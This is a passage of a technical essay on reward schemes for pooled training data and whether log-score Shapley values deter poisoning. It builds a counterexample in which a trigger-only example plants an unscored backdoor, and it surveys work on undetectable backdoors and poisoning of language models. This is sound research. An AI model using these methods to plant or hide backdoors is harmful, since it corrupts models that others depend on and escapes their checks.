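$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p(k)\log\frac{p(k)}{q(k)}$$

$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is zero when $p$ and $q$ are the same and positive otherwise, because $\log z \le z - 1$, with equality only at $z = 1$. Setting $z = q(k)/p(k)$ and averaging over $p$ gives $-\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \le 0$.

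The proof of Proposition 3.2 in the paper by Sim and colleagues applies this to the whole validation set. Source $i$ has the true dataset $\bar{D}_i$ and doesn't know $T^*$, so it considers every validation set $T$ that the mediator might hold and gives it the probability $p(T \mid \bar{D}_i)$. If the source submits some other dataset $D_i$, the term $\log p(T)$ is the same as before and cancels out of the comparison. The expected loss is

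$$\sum_T p(T \mid \bar{D}_i)\log p(T \mid \bar{D}_i) - \sum_T p(T \mid \bar{D}_i)\log p(T \mid D_i) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(T \mid \bar{D}_i)\,\|\,p(T \mid D_i)\big)$$

This is never negative, so no submission beats the honest one on average.

The proposition also states that the loss is strictly positive whenever $D_i$ leads to different model parameters. But the divergence is positive only when the two datasets lead to different predictions about the validation set. A backdoor can change the parameters without changing those predictions if its trigger doesn't appear in the validation set.

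A strict loss can also be small. In the earlier example, hospital A raised the probability of disease from $2/3$ to $7/10$ by submitting its stained cells twice. A expects to lose 0.0026 per cell under the log score, about 5% of what its data are worth on that cell.

### From one dataset to coalitions and semivalues

In a coalition, the model learns from other sources' data as well as source $i$'s. Source $i$ knows neither the validation set nor the other sources' data, so it has to average over both. For any given data $D_S$ from the others, its expected loss is again a Kullback-Leibler divergence, this time between the predictions from $\bar{D}_i$ and $D_S$ together and those from $D_i$ and $D_S$ together. This divergence is never negative, so its average over $D_S$ is never negative either.

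Proposition 4.1 extends this to the semivalue. As with accuracy, only the coalitions that include source $i$ matter, so its expected loss is

$$\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} w_{|S|}\;\mathbb{E}_{D_S \mid \bar{D}_i}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(T \mid \bar{D}_i, D_S)\,\|\,p(T \mid D_i, D_S)\big)\Big]$$

For instance, suppose that honest data give a certain cell a 0.9 probability of disease in every coalition that hospital C joins. C's altered data lower this probability, most of all when C is alone:

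| Coalition | Probability with C's altered data | Expected loss | Weight in C's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.60 | 0.226 | 1/3 |
| A and C | 0.80 | 0.037 | 1/6 |
| B and C | 0.80 | 0.037 | 1/6 |
| A, B and C | 0.88 | 0.002 | 1/3 |

C's Shapley value falls by 0.088 on this cell, and 85% of that comes from the model trained on C's data alone.

The argument holds only if source $i$ believes that the other sources are honest. It averages over their data using the agreed model, in which honest data from one hospital help predict what another hospital will have seen. If C thinks that B invented its data, this average no longer matches what C expects, and C may do better by offsetting B's errors, as A could by duplicating its stained cells.

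Every source being honest is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no source gains by being the only one to change strategy. Sim and colleagues also think honesty is the easiest outcome to coordinate on. They add that the sources have no better equilibrium under the Shapley value, because the rewards add up to the value of the full pool, which is highest on average when all the data are honest. But a smaller total doesn't mean that every source gets less, so this argument doesn't rule out another equilibrium that some source would prefer.

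What about a hospital that mainly wants to earn more than its rivals? Proposition 4.2 says that a source that departs from honesty expects to lose at least as much as any other source does. We can work out by how much it falls behind a rival $k$. Write $L(S)$ for the expected loss in value of the coalition made up of $S$ and source $i$. Relative to $k$, source $i$ falls by

$$\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i,k\}} \left(w_{|S|} + w_{|S|+1}\right) L(S)$$

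With three hospitals and the Shapley value, both coefficients are one half, so C falls behind A by 0.131, which is half its loss when alone plus half its loss with B. C loses 0.088, and A gains the other 0.043 because A's data now add more to C's.

### What the sources have to believe

The guarantees rest on five assumptions, and Sim and colleagues defend each of them:

| Assumption | Defence |
|---|---|
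| Each source submits one dataset. | The mediator can check identities, and other researchers have designed a version of the Shapley value that makes cloning unprofitable. |
| All sources agree on a Bayesian model, including its starting probabilities and how each dataset relates to the parameters. | They can settle these from public or past data, vote on them or let the mediator decide. |
| The validation set follows the agreed model. | A trusted mediator can collect it from real cases and remove outliers. |
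| Each source believes that the others' data follow the model. | Honesty is the natural outcome to expect, and sources can clean their own data. |
| The mediator doesn't tamper with the validation set or collude with a source. | Sources can use third-party platforms, contracts and checks. |

The agreed model can let datasets relate to the parameters in different ways. If one hospital's measurements are noisier than the rest, it can tell the mediator, and the model will account for it. A hospital might understate its noise to make its data look better, but in a test, the value of a source's data fell as its reported noise level moved away from the true one.

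Several of the defences are just that other papers make the same assumption. That is reasonable for a first theoretical result, but it does little to help a group of hospitals judge whether the assumptions fit their own case. The agreed model is probably the hardest to get right, because nobody has firm beliefs about the starting probabilities of individual weights in a neural network.

### Where the idea came from

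The log-score function has a longer history under the name of pointwise mutual information. For two datasets $a$ and $b$, this is

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a, b) = \log\frac{p(a, b)}{p(a)\,p(b)} = \log p(b \mid a) - \log p(b)$$

Sim and colleagues value a coalition by the pointwise mutual information between its data and the validation set. This is positive when seeing one dataset makes the other more probable. Its average over all possible datasets is their mutual information, which measures how much we learn about one from seeing the other.

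Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, used it to pay for data when the buyer has no validation set. They score each source by the pointwise mutual information between its data and the other sources' data, using a payment rule that Kong and Schoenebeck proposed for forecasts in 2018. In the hospital example, the mediator would pay C according to how well its images help predict A's and B's. If A and B are honest, C can't make its images more informative about theirs by tampering, so it does best on average by being honest too.

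The mediator rescales the scores so that payments are never negative and never exceed the budget. This requires knowing the highest and lowest possible scores in advance. Chen and colleagues point out that someone with no data can submit made-up data and still get paid, because no payment is below zero.

They wanted a strictly lower reward for any dataset that leads to wrong conclusions about the parameters. If the parameters can take only finitely many values, this requires the other sources to hold enough data between them to tell those values apart. They name one exception where the values are continuous, which is estimating the average of a bell-shaped distribution whose spread is known. They say the rule catches copying and withholding in that case, but not necessarily other changes.

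This exception looks like a mistake. Suppose the unknown average has a prior variance of 1, and two sources each have one measurement with an error variance of 1. A source that measured $x$ expects the other's measurement to be around $x/2$. If it reports $x'$ instead of $x$, its expected score falls by $(x - x')^2/12$, which is positive for any false report.

The rule falls short on fairness. Pointwise mutual information is symmetric, so two sources always get the same score, however different their data. In an example from Sim and colleagues, one source has 400 data points and the other has 300. The peer-based rule rewards them equally, but their Shapley values under the log score are 0.098 and 0.066. With more sources, the rule scores each one against a different set of data and ignores how the rest is divided among the others. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee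 that more accurate data will earn more.

*Truthful Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information* (Zheng, Qi and colleagues, 2024) instead compared each source's data with a test set. It is an earlier version of the paper on matching background colours to the test images. In its plots for estimating an average, a provider's expected score fell when the provider shifted all its data, which also goes against the exception above.

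They made the score much easier to compute. Calculating the probability of a whole test set usually means averaging over every possible setting of the parameters. Zheng and colleagues showed that one setting $\eta$ is enough, and that any choice of $\eta$ gives the same answer:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(d, t) = \log\frac{p(\eta \mid d)\;p(\eta \mid t)}{p(\eta)\;p(\eta \mid d, t)}$$

We can check the formula with hospital A's three diseased stained cells and one healthy one, and a test set of one diseased cell. A's data raise the probability that the test cell is diseased from $1/2$ to $2/3$, so the score should be $\log(4/3)$. Now let $\eta$ be a disease rate of one half. Its probability density is 1 before any data, 1.25 after A's data, 1 after the test cell and 0.9375 after both. The formula gives $\log(1.25/0.9375)$, which also equals $\log(4/3)$.

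The later version of the paper tested the formula on pairs of small image datasets built to share a known amount of information. Even with a simple logistic regression, the rank correlation between the estimated and true orders was 0.97 to 0.98 on three image collections, compared with 0.63 to 0.77 for the best alternative method.

Zheng and colleagues also proved two limits. First, if a provider knows something relevant that isn't in its dataset, no useful rule can guarantee honesty in general. Sim and colleagues avoid this by defining the true dataset to include everything a source knows, which assumes that a hospital can express its knowledge as data. Second, a provider may regret being honest once it sees its score, even though honesty was its best choice beforehand. Only a constant payment would prevent such regret.

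The score is unfair here because it ignores what the other sources contribute. In the earlier example, 250 copied data points outscored 300 new ones when each dataset was evaluated alone. Semivalues correct this, and the main theoretical contribution of Sim and colleagues was to show that sources still benefit from being honest once semivalues are added.

### The Brier score and average probabilities

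The log score isn't the only candidate. Sim and colleagues show that any strictly proper scoring rule can take its place in the valuation function, and they name the Brier score as an example. With several classes, it adds up the squared differences over all of them:

$$\sum_k \left(q_k - \mathbf{1}[y = k]\right)^2$$

With two classes, the Brier score is twice the single squared difference used earlier. Lower is better, so a mediator would have to reverse the sign before basing payments on it. A model that gives the correct class a probability near zero can have an arbitrarily bad log score, but its Brier score never exceeds 2. A single mislabelled validation image could therefore reduce a hospital's pay much more under the log score. Sim and colleagues ran no experiments with the Brier score.

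A simpler proposal comes from database research. Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *P-Shapley*, replaced accuracy with the average probability that the model gives to the correct class:

$$U_p(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_S(y_j \mid x_j)$$

Their motivating example has four validation points. Adding a new training point changes the model's probabilities for the correct classes from 0.6, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. Accuracy stays at 75%, so the new point appears worthless, but the average probability rises from 0.55 to 0.65. In a refinement, they pass each probability through a convex function, such as the square, so that a rise from 0.9 to 1 counts for more than a rise from 0.6 to 0.7.

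This measure responds to the changes that accuracy misses, but it isn't a proper score. For a cell with an honest probability of disease of 0.9, the expected scores are:

| Model's probability of disease | Accuracy | Log score | Brier score (lower is better) | Average probability | Its square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.551 | 0.360 | 0.580 | 0.340 |
| 0.90 (honest) | 0.90 | −0.325 | 0.180 | 0.820 | 0.730 |
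| 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.470 | 0.196 | 0.892 | 0.882 |

The log and Brier scores are best when the model gives the honest probability. The average probability is higher when the model exaggerates, and squaring increases the reward for exaggeration. A hospital could exploit this by sending its data twice. Duplicating Hospital A's stained cells would raise its expected score from 0.556 to 0.567, but wouldn't change its reward under accuracy. The average probability is therefore a worse incentive for honesty than accuracy, because it rewards a source for making the model overconfident.

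Xia and colleagues had a different purpose. They wanted to value individual training examples more precisely, and their experiments involved no dishonest sources or backdoors. In one test, they randomly shuffled the labels of 20% of the training examples and checked whether those examples received the lowest values. A result of 1 means a perfect separation. With logistic regression, they found:

| Score behind the Shapley value | Forest cover | Wind | Clothing images | CIFAR-10 |
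|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.678 | 0.758 | 0.828 | 0.982 |
| Log score | 0.621 | 0.734 | 0.819 | 0.975 |
| Average probability | 0.680 | 0.800 | 0.857 | 0.981 |
| Average probability, best convex function overall | 0.707 | 0.806 | 0.856 | 0.985 |

The log score did worse than accuracy on all four datasets. It also did worse in a test that removed the most valuable examples first and measured how quickly the model deteriorated. On the forest data, the weighted drop in accuracy (larger is better) was 0.041 when examples were ranked by the log score, 0.318 by accuracy and 0.381 by average probability. Accuracy also did better than the log score with a second type of classifier. However, the log score gave more stable values than accuracy across repeated calculations.

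A few validation points with very low probabilities may dominate the total, which would explain why a strictly proper score can rank examples badly, but Xia and colleagues didn't test this. Their results also concern single examples and may not apply to a hospital's whole dataset. Still, they suggest that a rule that is right for encouraging honesty can be poor for finding the most useful data.

They also offer a proof that probabilities retain more entropy (a measure of information) than right-or-wrong results, but the proof is wrong. Under their definitions, a probability spread evenly between 0 and 1 has zero entropy, while the result of comparing it with one half has one bit, like a coin toss. The intuition is still sound, since we can work out the top label from the probabilities but not the other way around.

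### How honest data fared in the experiments

Sim and colleagues tested the log-score rule on four combinations of model and data, usually with three sources:

- a Gaussian process, a flexible method for fitting curves, on 1,000 points generated from a known formula
- Bayesian logistic regression on 990 heart disease records
- a small Bayesian neural network that predicts a power plant's output, on 9,568 records
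- Bayesian logistic regression on nearly 14,000 images of blood cells in eight types

One source tried six strategies while the rest stayed honest. It sent its data unchanged, withheld half of it, added errors to the outputs, sent three copies of everything, added noise to the inputs, or injected the made-up points described earlier.

With three sources, honest data earned the highest average Shapley value on the first three datasets. When the dishonest source sent less useful data, the other sources' values rose, as fairness requires. Changing the size of the validation set didn't alter the result, but small sets made the values noisier. Honest data also still earned higher values when the validation inputs were distributed differently from the source's own inputs.

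In further tests, they used more sources. The table leaves out the injected points.

| Submission | 20 sources, generated data | 6 sources, blood cells |
|---|---|---|
| Honest data | 0.01608 | 1.1600 |
| Half the data | 0.01099 | 1.1163 |
| Errors in the outputs | 0.01137 | 1.1215 |
| Three copies | 0.01605 | 1.1666 |
| Noise in the inputs | 0.00620 | 1.1534 |

With 20 sources, submitting data honestly earned only 0.00003 more than triplicating it. The values for triplicated data had a standard deviation of 0.006 across the 20 runs, so this is no evidence of a difference. On the blood cell images, triplicating earned more, contrary to the caption of the paper's table. That gap is smaller than the standard deviation of either figure, but it is probably real, because duplication also earned more in the three-source tests on the same images.

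This is consistent with the proof, which applies only to a source that shares the model's starting assumptions. A source that knew these assumptions were too vague for the blood cells wouldn't share them, and could expect to profit from copying.

Some of the penalties were also small. On the blood cell data, a source that withheld half its images lost less than 4% of its reward, and one that mislabelled 5% of its images lost about 3%. With 20 sources and generated data, a source that withheld half its data lost 32%. A hospital with even a modest outside reason to withhold or alter its images might accept a loss of 3% or 4%.

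They also varied the weights of the semivalue. On the power plant data, giving small coalitions more weight made a source's reward depend less on another source's mislabelled data. This also reduced fairness, because rewards reflected less of what the other sources contributed.

None of the dishonest strategies tested was a backdoor, and the experiments didn't compare the log score with accuracy. Sim and colleagues say they don't claim to outperform accuracy-based valuation. Withholding data or adding errors would probably have lowered accuracy as well, so the tests don't show how much of the protection comes from using probabilities.

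### Computing cost and the restriction to Bayesian models

A Bayesian model averages its predictions over all plausible parameter settings. Apart from the Gaussian process, the models in these experiments had to approximate that average by sampling. The software ran four chains, each with 1,000 warm-up steps and 2,000 samples. For the neural network, computing the Shapley values for one strategy took about an hour for all eight coalitions of three sources. At that rate, the 64 coalitions of six sources would take about eight hours.

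That network had four inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units, for a total of about 600 parameters. The time grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and a modern image network has millions. The guarantee of honesty also holds for semivalues estimated from a sample of coalitions, provided the estimates are right on average.

Ordinary neural networks also produce probabilities, so a mediator could pay by their log score. But the proofs don't cover models trained by minimising a loss.

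A group of hospitals could compromise by training a small Bayesian classifier on the output of a fixed, ready-made image network. The blood-cell experiment did this, reducing each image to 50 numbers before the Bayesian step. This makes the calculation practical, but the hidden triggers of Saha and colleagues worked best against a fixed network with a simple classifier on top.

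## When a probability score still misses a backdoor

Under the log score, a source expects to lose money if its data distort the probabilities that the model gives to the validation labels. But the mediator still calculates the score only on the validation examples. If a backdoor changes the model only on triggered inputs, and the validation set has none, the log score can stay exactly the same.

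### A missing condition in the proof

Sim and colleagues state that every submission that changes the trained model lowers the source's expected reward, but their proof covers only submissions that also change the predictions about the validation set. The claim needs this extra condition because a trained Bayesian model is a posterior, meaning the updated probabilities of the possible parameter values, and two different posteriors can give identical predictions for every validation input.

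The paper's appendix nearly states the condition. Its version of the proof for other scoring rules correctly refers to data that change the inference about "model parameters and predictions", but its proof for semivalues treats a change in the inference about parameters as the same thing as a change in predictions.

Chen and colleagues' earlier work on paying for data without a validation set uses a rule that is always truthful, but penalises a wrong posterior only if the other sources' data can reveal the error. Similarly, a validation set has to contain data that can reveal the error.

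With the condition added, the log-score rule penalises any submission that changes the predictions for the validation data in at least one coalition that counts towards the source's reward. The guarantee is still useful, but it doesn't cover every backdoor.

### A counterexample with two weights

The following counterexample isn't in their paper. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which they name as an example of a model their result covers. The model predicts a number $y$ from an ordinary feature $x_1$ and a trigger feature $x_2$:

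$$y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \varepsilon$$

Before any data arrive, the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ have independent normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise $\varepsilon$ is normal with mean 0 and a known variance of 1. In all honest data and all validation data, $x_2 = 0$.

Honest data therefore say nothing about $w_2$, and its average stays at 0. Now a source adds one example with $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$ and $y = 10$. The average of the trigger weight becomes

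$$\frac{1 \times 10}{1 + 1^2} = 5$$

and its variance falls from 1 to 1/2. The added example has no ordinary feature, so it gives no information about $w_1$, and the distribution of $w_1$ stays exactly as it was. For a validation input with $x_2 = 0$, the model predicts a normal distribution with mean $\bar{w}_1 x_1$ and variance $1 + x_1^2\,\mathrm{Var}(w_1)$, where $\bar{w}_1$ is the average of $w_1$. The trigger weight appears in neither expression.

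So the posterior has changed, but every validation prediction is the same, however large the validation set. The same is true in every coalition, because the other sources' data also have $x_2 = 0$. The source's semivalue doesn't change, yet adding the trigger to any input raises the model's prediction by 5. Replacing the log score with another strictly proper score wouldn't help, since the predictions are identical.

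The penalty is strict again as soon as the trigger can appear in the validation set. Suppose the honest data are ten examples with $x_1 = 1$ and an average output of 1. A validation example with both features equal to 1 would then lower the source's expected log score by 7.9. One such example among 1,000 would lower the average score by about 0.008, or 3% of what the honest data add to the score on an ordinary example.

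How special is this model? Three of its features matter:

- The prior treats the weights as independent. With a prior correlation of 0.5 and the same ten honest examples, the added example would move the average of $w_1$ from 0.909 to 1.154, which affects ordinary predictions.
- The noise variance is known. If the model had to estimate it, an output as extreme as 10 would suggest noisier data and make all predictions less certain.
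- The added example shares no feature with ordinary data. Most regression models have an intercept, a constant that enters every prediction, so an added example usually shares at least that.

Logistic regression has no separate noise variance, so classification avoids the problem with the noise. With independent priors and no intercept, an example that contains only the trigger changes only the trigger's weight, so the counterexample also works for logistic regression.

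### When the poisoned example resembles ordinary data

A poisoned image normally looks like an image of a cell with a mark on it, not like a mark on an empty background. To represent this, let the added example have the ordinary feature as well, so that $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 1$ and $y = 10$. The model must now decide how much of the surprising output to attribute to each feature. With $n$ honest examples, all with $x_1 = 1$ and an average output of 1, the averages of the weights are

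$$\bar{w}_1 = \frac{2n+10}{2n+3}, \qquad \bar{w}_2 = \frac{9n+10}{2n+3}$$

Without the added example, $\bar{w}_1$ would be $n/(n+1)$. The table gives the expected loss under the log score on one validation example with $x_1 = 1$ and no trigger.

| Honest examples | Ordinary weight without poison | Ordinary weight with poison | Trigger weight with poison | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 1.304 | 4.35 | 0.072 |
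| 100 | 0.990 | 1.034 | 4.48 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 1.003 | 4.50 | 0.00001 |

With ten honest examples, the log score penalises the backdoor. With 1,000, the loss is about 7,000 times smaller, although the backdoor is slightly stronger. This is because the honest examples fix the ordinary weight, so only the trigger weight can change to fit the odd output.

More copies of the poisoned example would make little difference. With 1,000 honest examples, the ordinary weight would never exceed 1.008 however many copies were added, while the trigger weight would approach 9.

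The source still expects to lose something, as the proof requires, but it will often gain. The true ordinary weight is uncertain even after 1,000 honest examples, and the poison may happen to push the estimate towards it. Given those examples, the probability that the poisoned model scores higher on an unlimited supply of ordinary validation examples is 47%. With ten honest examples, it is 26%.

Hospital C's expected loss also depends on who owns the honest examples. If all 1,000 belong to C, its poison barely lowers the score of any coalition it joins. If C has only ten and A and B have 500 each, the model trained on C's data alone still loses 0.072. That model has a third of the weight in C's Shapley value, so C expects to lose 0.024 per validation example, almost all of it from that one coalition. Poisoning is therefore much riskier for a small hospital than for a large one.

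### From two weights to a neural network

A neural network separates a trigger from the rest of the input less completely than the two-weight model does. The pixels in the corner of an image have their own weights in the first layer, but the later layers process the trigger and the rest of the image together. A poisoned example can therefore affect predictions for ordinary images, even if that corner is black in all of them.

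Large networks have plenty of room to learn a second rule alongside the first. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) formalizes this idea as memorization capacity, which counts how many irrelevant groups of inputs a type of model could label in any way while still classifying real data correctly. A model with spare weights can hold both rules, but if a model has only one weight and every real example uses it, a new rule must disturb the old one.

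They prove that an attacker who only adds examples can backdoor a linear classifier when the clean data leave some direction unused. The number of poisoned examples required doesn't grow with the clean dataset, so their share of the training data can become vanishingly small. If the model has far more dimensions than the data use, and the classes are well separated, a randomly chosen direction works as a trigger, and the attacker doesn't need to know which inputs occur in practice. Their theorems guarantee a small error on clean data, but not that the probabilities stay the same. The two-weight example gives a stronger result about the probabilities but applies to far fewer cases.

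The best evidence from real networks on a finer measure than accuracy comes from Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They put a small red square on 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and relabelled those images as a single class. They then trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of the data, so the number of poisoned images varied between networks. For each of a range of images, they averaged the margin across networks. The margin measures how clearly a network favours the correct label over the others. On images with the square, the margin in favour of the attacker's label rose steadily with the number of poisoned training images, while on clean images the margin did not depend on that number.

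A steady margin implies fairly steady probabilities, so a log score on clean images would probably have changed very little. But the networks weren't Bayesian, the result is an average over many networks, and nobody calculated a reward.

Souly and colleagues needed roughly the same number of poisoned documents at every model size. This resembles the single poisoned example that works as well among 1,000 honest ones as among ten, though their study didn't involve rewards.

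It therefore remains a conjecture that a hospital could backdoor a large Bayesian network and expect to lose almost no reward under the log score, though I think this is likely for a hospital with a lot of clean data. The direct test would be to train the same network with and without the poison, in every coalition, and compare the rewards.

The arrangement that requires less computation, a small Bayesian classifier on top of a fixed image network, is closer to the counterexample. If the fixed network has an output that is zero for all clean images and positive for triggered ones, that output acts as the trigger feature. In their blood-cell experiment, however, Sim and colleagues kept only the 50 directions in which the network's outputs varied most. Clean images don't vary along a direction they never use, so this step would tend to discard that direction. An attacker would then have to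 use directions that clean images also use, and would be more likely to change predictions on clean images.

### Made-up data outside the normal range

One experiment by Sim and colleagues seems to contradict all this. The made-up points that paid off when a source was scored partly on its own held-out data backfired when the mediator had a separate validation set, even though that set contained no such points:

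| Test | Honest data | With injected points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 sources, data from a formula | 0.016 | −0.006 |
| 6 sources, blood cells | 1.160 | 1.140 |

In the first test, the source lost more than it would have earned honestly. The result varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.016 for the injected data, but the average drop was far too large to be due to chance. In the second test, the source lost less than 2% of its reward.

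The score could detect the injected points because they lay close to the ordinary data. They were copies of real points with a made-up output and two features changed to only 0.1 below the lowest values the source had observed. In the test with the formula, ordinary features range from 0 to 1, so the copies sit just outside the normal range.

That test used a Gaussian process, which assumes that nearby inputs have similar outputs. A setting called the length scale determines how quickly the similarity fades with distance. If the length scale were 0.5 for both features, the model would assume a correlation of 0.96 between an injected point and an ordinary point at the edge of the normal range. A wrong output at the injected point would then worsen predictions inside that range. If the injected point were three length scales away, the correlation would be about 0.01, and the wrong output would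 only slightly worsen ordinary predictions.

The blood-cell test used logistic regression, where the sharing is even more direct because each feature has one weight per cell type, and the model uses the same weights inside and outside the normal range. The copies also kept the other 48 features of real images, so a model trained on them learned to assign ordinary-looking cells to the wrong type. The source added about 220 copies to about 2,200 honest images. That many honest images may explain why the loss was so small, just as 1,000 honest examples keep the ordinary weight from changing much in the two-weight model.

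This experiment didn't test a backdoor, because the source didn't try to leave ordinary predictions unchanged, and Sim and colleagues didn't report whether the trained model followed the made-up rule on new inputs outside the range. A fairer comparison would add a feature to the blood-cell data that is zero in every honest image, and mislabel the images where it isn't zero. If the model's prior treated the weights as independent, the analysis above predicts almost no loss.

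### How a cap on rewards restores indifference

Even when a backdoor does lower the log score, a limited budget can hide the loss. The log-score reward has no fixed upper limit, so the mediator may have to impose one. Sim and colleagues illustrate this with three sources and a cap of 0.06:

$$r_i = \min(\phi_i,\ 0.06)$$

In one experiment, honest data and three copies of the same data both had Shapley values above 0.06. The copies had a lower value, but both submissions earned exactly 0.06, so duplication no longer reduced the reward.

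The same would happen with a clumsy backdoor. Suppose hospital C's honest data are worth 0.075 and its poisoned data 0.065. Poisoning would reduce C's reward by 0.010 without the cap, but with the cap C receives 0.06 either way. A source whose honest data are worth well above the cap can damage the model by up to that margin without losing any reward, and the sources with the most valuable data are in this position. Rewarding sources with copies of the trained model instead of money doesn't avoid the problem, because a model's quality has an upper limit too.

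Sim and colleagues conclude that the capped reward is still truthful, just not strictly so. Even this can fail when the cap applies only some of the time. Suppose a source has seen eight diseased cells and no healthy ones, and the model starts out treating every disease rate as equally likely. The honest model gives the next cell a 0.9 probability of disease. If the source submits only two of its cells, the model gives 0.75. Consider a validation set of one cell and a cap of 0.3:

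| Submission | Score if diseased | Score if healthy | Expected score | Expected score with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight cells | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0.109 |
| Two cells | 0.405 | −0.693 | 0.296 | 0.201 |

The cap removes the extra reward for being confident and right, but leaves the penalty for being confident and wrong. Withholding data nearly doubles the expected payment. The effect would usually be weaker for a score averaged over many validation images, because the average varies less.

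The mediator could instead scale the rewards down. If it chooses the scale in advance and never needs the cap, all the guarantees still hold. If it divides every reward by the largest one, the source with the most valuable data always gets the full budget, so it would earn the same from any submission that kept it in first place. The paper offers a weaker guarantee for a variant that adds a constant to the divisor, which is that honest data maximise the ratio of the expected reward to the expected divisor. But a source cares about the expected value of the ratio, which honest data may not maximise.

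### Backdoors planted by whoever trains the model

If a better score can't solve the problem, more testing may not either. Cryptographers have proved that no feasible amount of testing will find some backdoors, but their strongest results concern an attacker with more power than a hospital that submits data.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company hides a backdoor in the model so that a small change to a rejected application, such as altering a few digits in the amount requested, guarantees approval. The company can then sell these changes to rejected customers.

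Their first method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The model reads part of each input as a message and part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, a hidden checker overrides the normal answer. Nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Both models would therefore produce the same outputs on a validation set of any practical size, and so get the same accuracy and log score. The backdoor can also survive further training by the bank.

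Someone who inspected the model's code might still spot the checker. The second method prevents this for a particular kind of network with one hidden layer, whose first layer consists of random numbers. The company runs the correct training procedure on the correct data but draws those numbers from a rigged source. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, nobody can efficiently tell the backdoored network from a clean one, even with all its weights and the training data. This backdoor is easier for others to exploit, because anyone who sees an input before and after the triggering change can reuse that change on other inputs.

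*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that the creator of a deep network can hide from an inspector who sees all the weights, even if the inspector has unlimited computing power. The earlier work relied on limits to that power. The paper also criticises the earlier work for not showing that the key gives its owner much advantage, since someone without the key might find equally harmful inputs.

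Hospital C can't carry out any of these attacks because it controls only a dataset. The mediator trains the model and can generate its own random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoned data would probably not achieve their kind of undetectability, because statistical tests can detect the traces it leaves in a model. The results would matter if the mediator outsourced the training or built on a ready-made network from somebody it didn't trust.

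### What a party that controls only data can hide

Khaddaj and colleagues' argument does apply to C. They assume an attacker who can alter a small share of the training data and nothing else, and they argue that a trigger is just another feature of the data. To illustrate this, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The altered pictures were plausible and correctly labelled, but adding a hat to a picture of something else made the model more likely to predict "cat".

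Some features act as triggers even though no attacker planted them. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a model trained on ImageNet predict "tennis ball", and antlers have a similar effect for deer in CIFAR-10. A detector that flagged every strong association between a pattern and a label would flag these too. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that any backdoor detection method must assume something about the data or the attack. They support this with examples but do not prove that detection is impossible.

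An honest dataset can also have the same effect as a backdoored one. Suppose hospital C's images of healthy cells often have a faint blue edge because of the way it prepares its slides. The edge helps identify healthy cells at C but not elsewhere. A model that learns this association behaves as if C had planted a backdoor, although C only submitted what it observed. Whatever C intended, the log score would penalise the association only if the mediator's images included diseased cells with blue edges.

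Manoj and Blum found cases where detection is possible. If the trigger is a small change compared with the gap between the classes, a linear model that must keep a wide gap can't fit both the clean and the poisoned examples, and this failure shows that something is wrong with the training data. They also show that, under certain assumptions, learning an accurate model without the backdoor is nearly equivalent to finding the poisoned examples. In those cases, a mediator can't expect a training method to remove the need to find them.

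In a later paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) shows that an attacker can't use poisoned labels to plant a trigger rule that a defender could never work out. To plant a rule, the attacker must train a model on examples with and without the trigger until it can tell new ones apart. A defender with equally many labelled examples can repeat that training and learn the rule just as well.

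Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added them up, and checked whether the remainder after division by 1024 was at least 512. These are the accuracies for one of the models, Gemma-2-9B, where guessing gives 0.50:

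| Triggered training examples | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The defender kept pace with the attacker when the rule was easy. With the hard rule, the model memorised many of its training examples but couldn't recognise new triggers, so the attacker had no working backdoor to hide.

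This helps the hospitals only if the mediator has examples that it already knows to be triggered. C's submission contains triggered images, so the mediator may well hold some, but nothing distinguishes them from the other images. Kaneko's theorem is about working out a trigger rule from known examples, not about detecting that a backdoor exists.

The theorem also requires the attacker to train on the same kind of triggered inputs that will later activate the backdoor, so it doesn't cover an attacker who carefully adjusts the poisoned images. One example is the hidden-trigger attack that Sim and colleagues cite, in which the poisoned images never show the trigger.

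## Defences that inspect the data or test for triggers

Accuracy and the log score both depend only on a model's predictions for the validation images. But a mediator who holds the hospitals' data can also inspect the submitted images, create new test images and examine the trained models. Researchers have built defences that use each of these approaches, mostly to protect a model rather than to set payments. To use a defence for setting payments, we also need to know how often it would penalise an honest hospital.

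### Measuring the distance from the validation set

*LAVA* (Just, Kang and colleagues, 2023) assigns a value to each training example without training the final model. It measures how far the whole training set is from the validation set, then how much each example adds to that distance.

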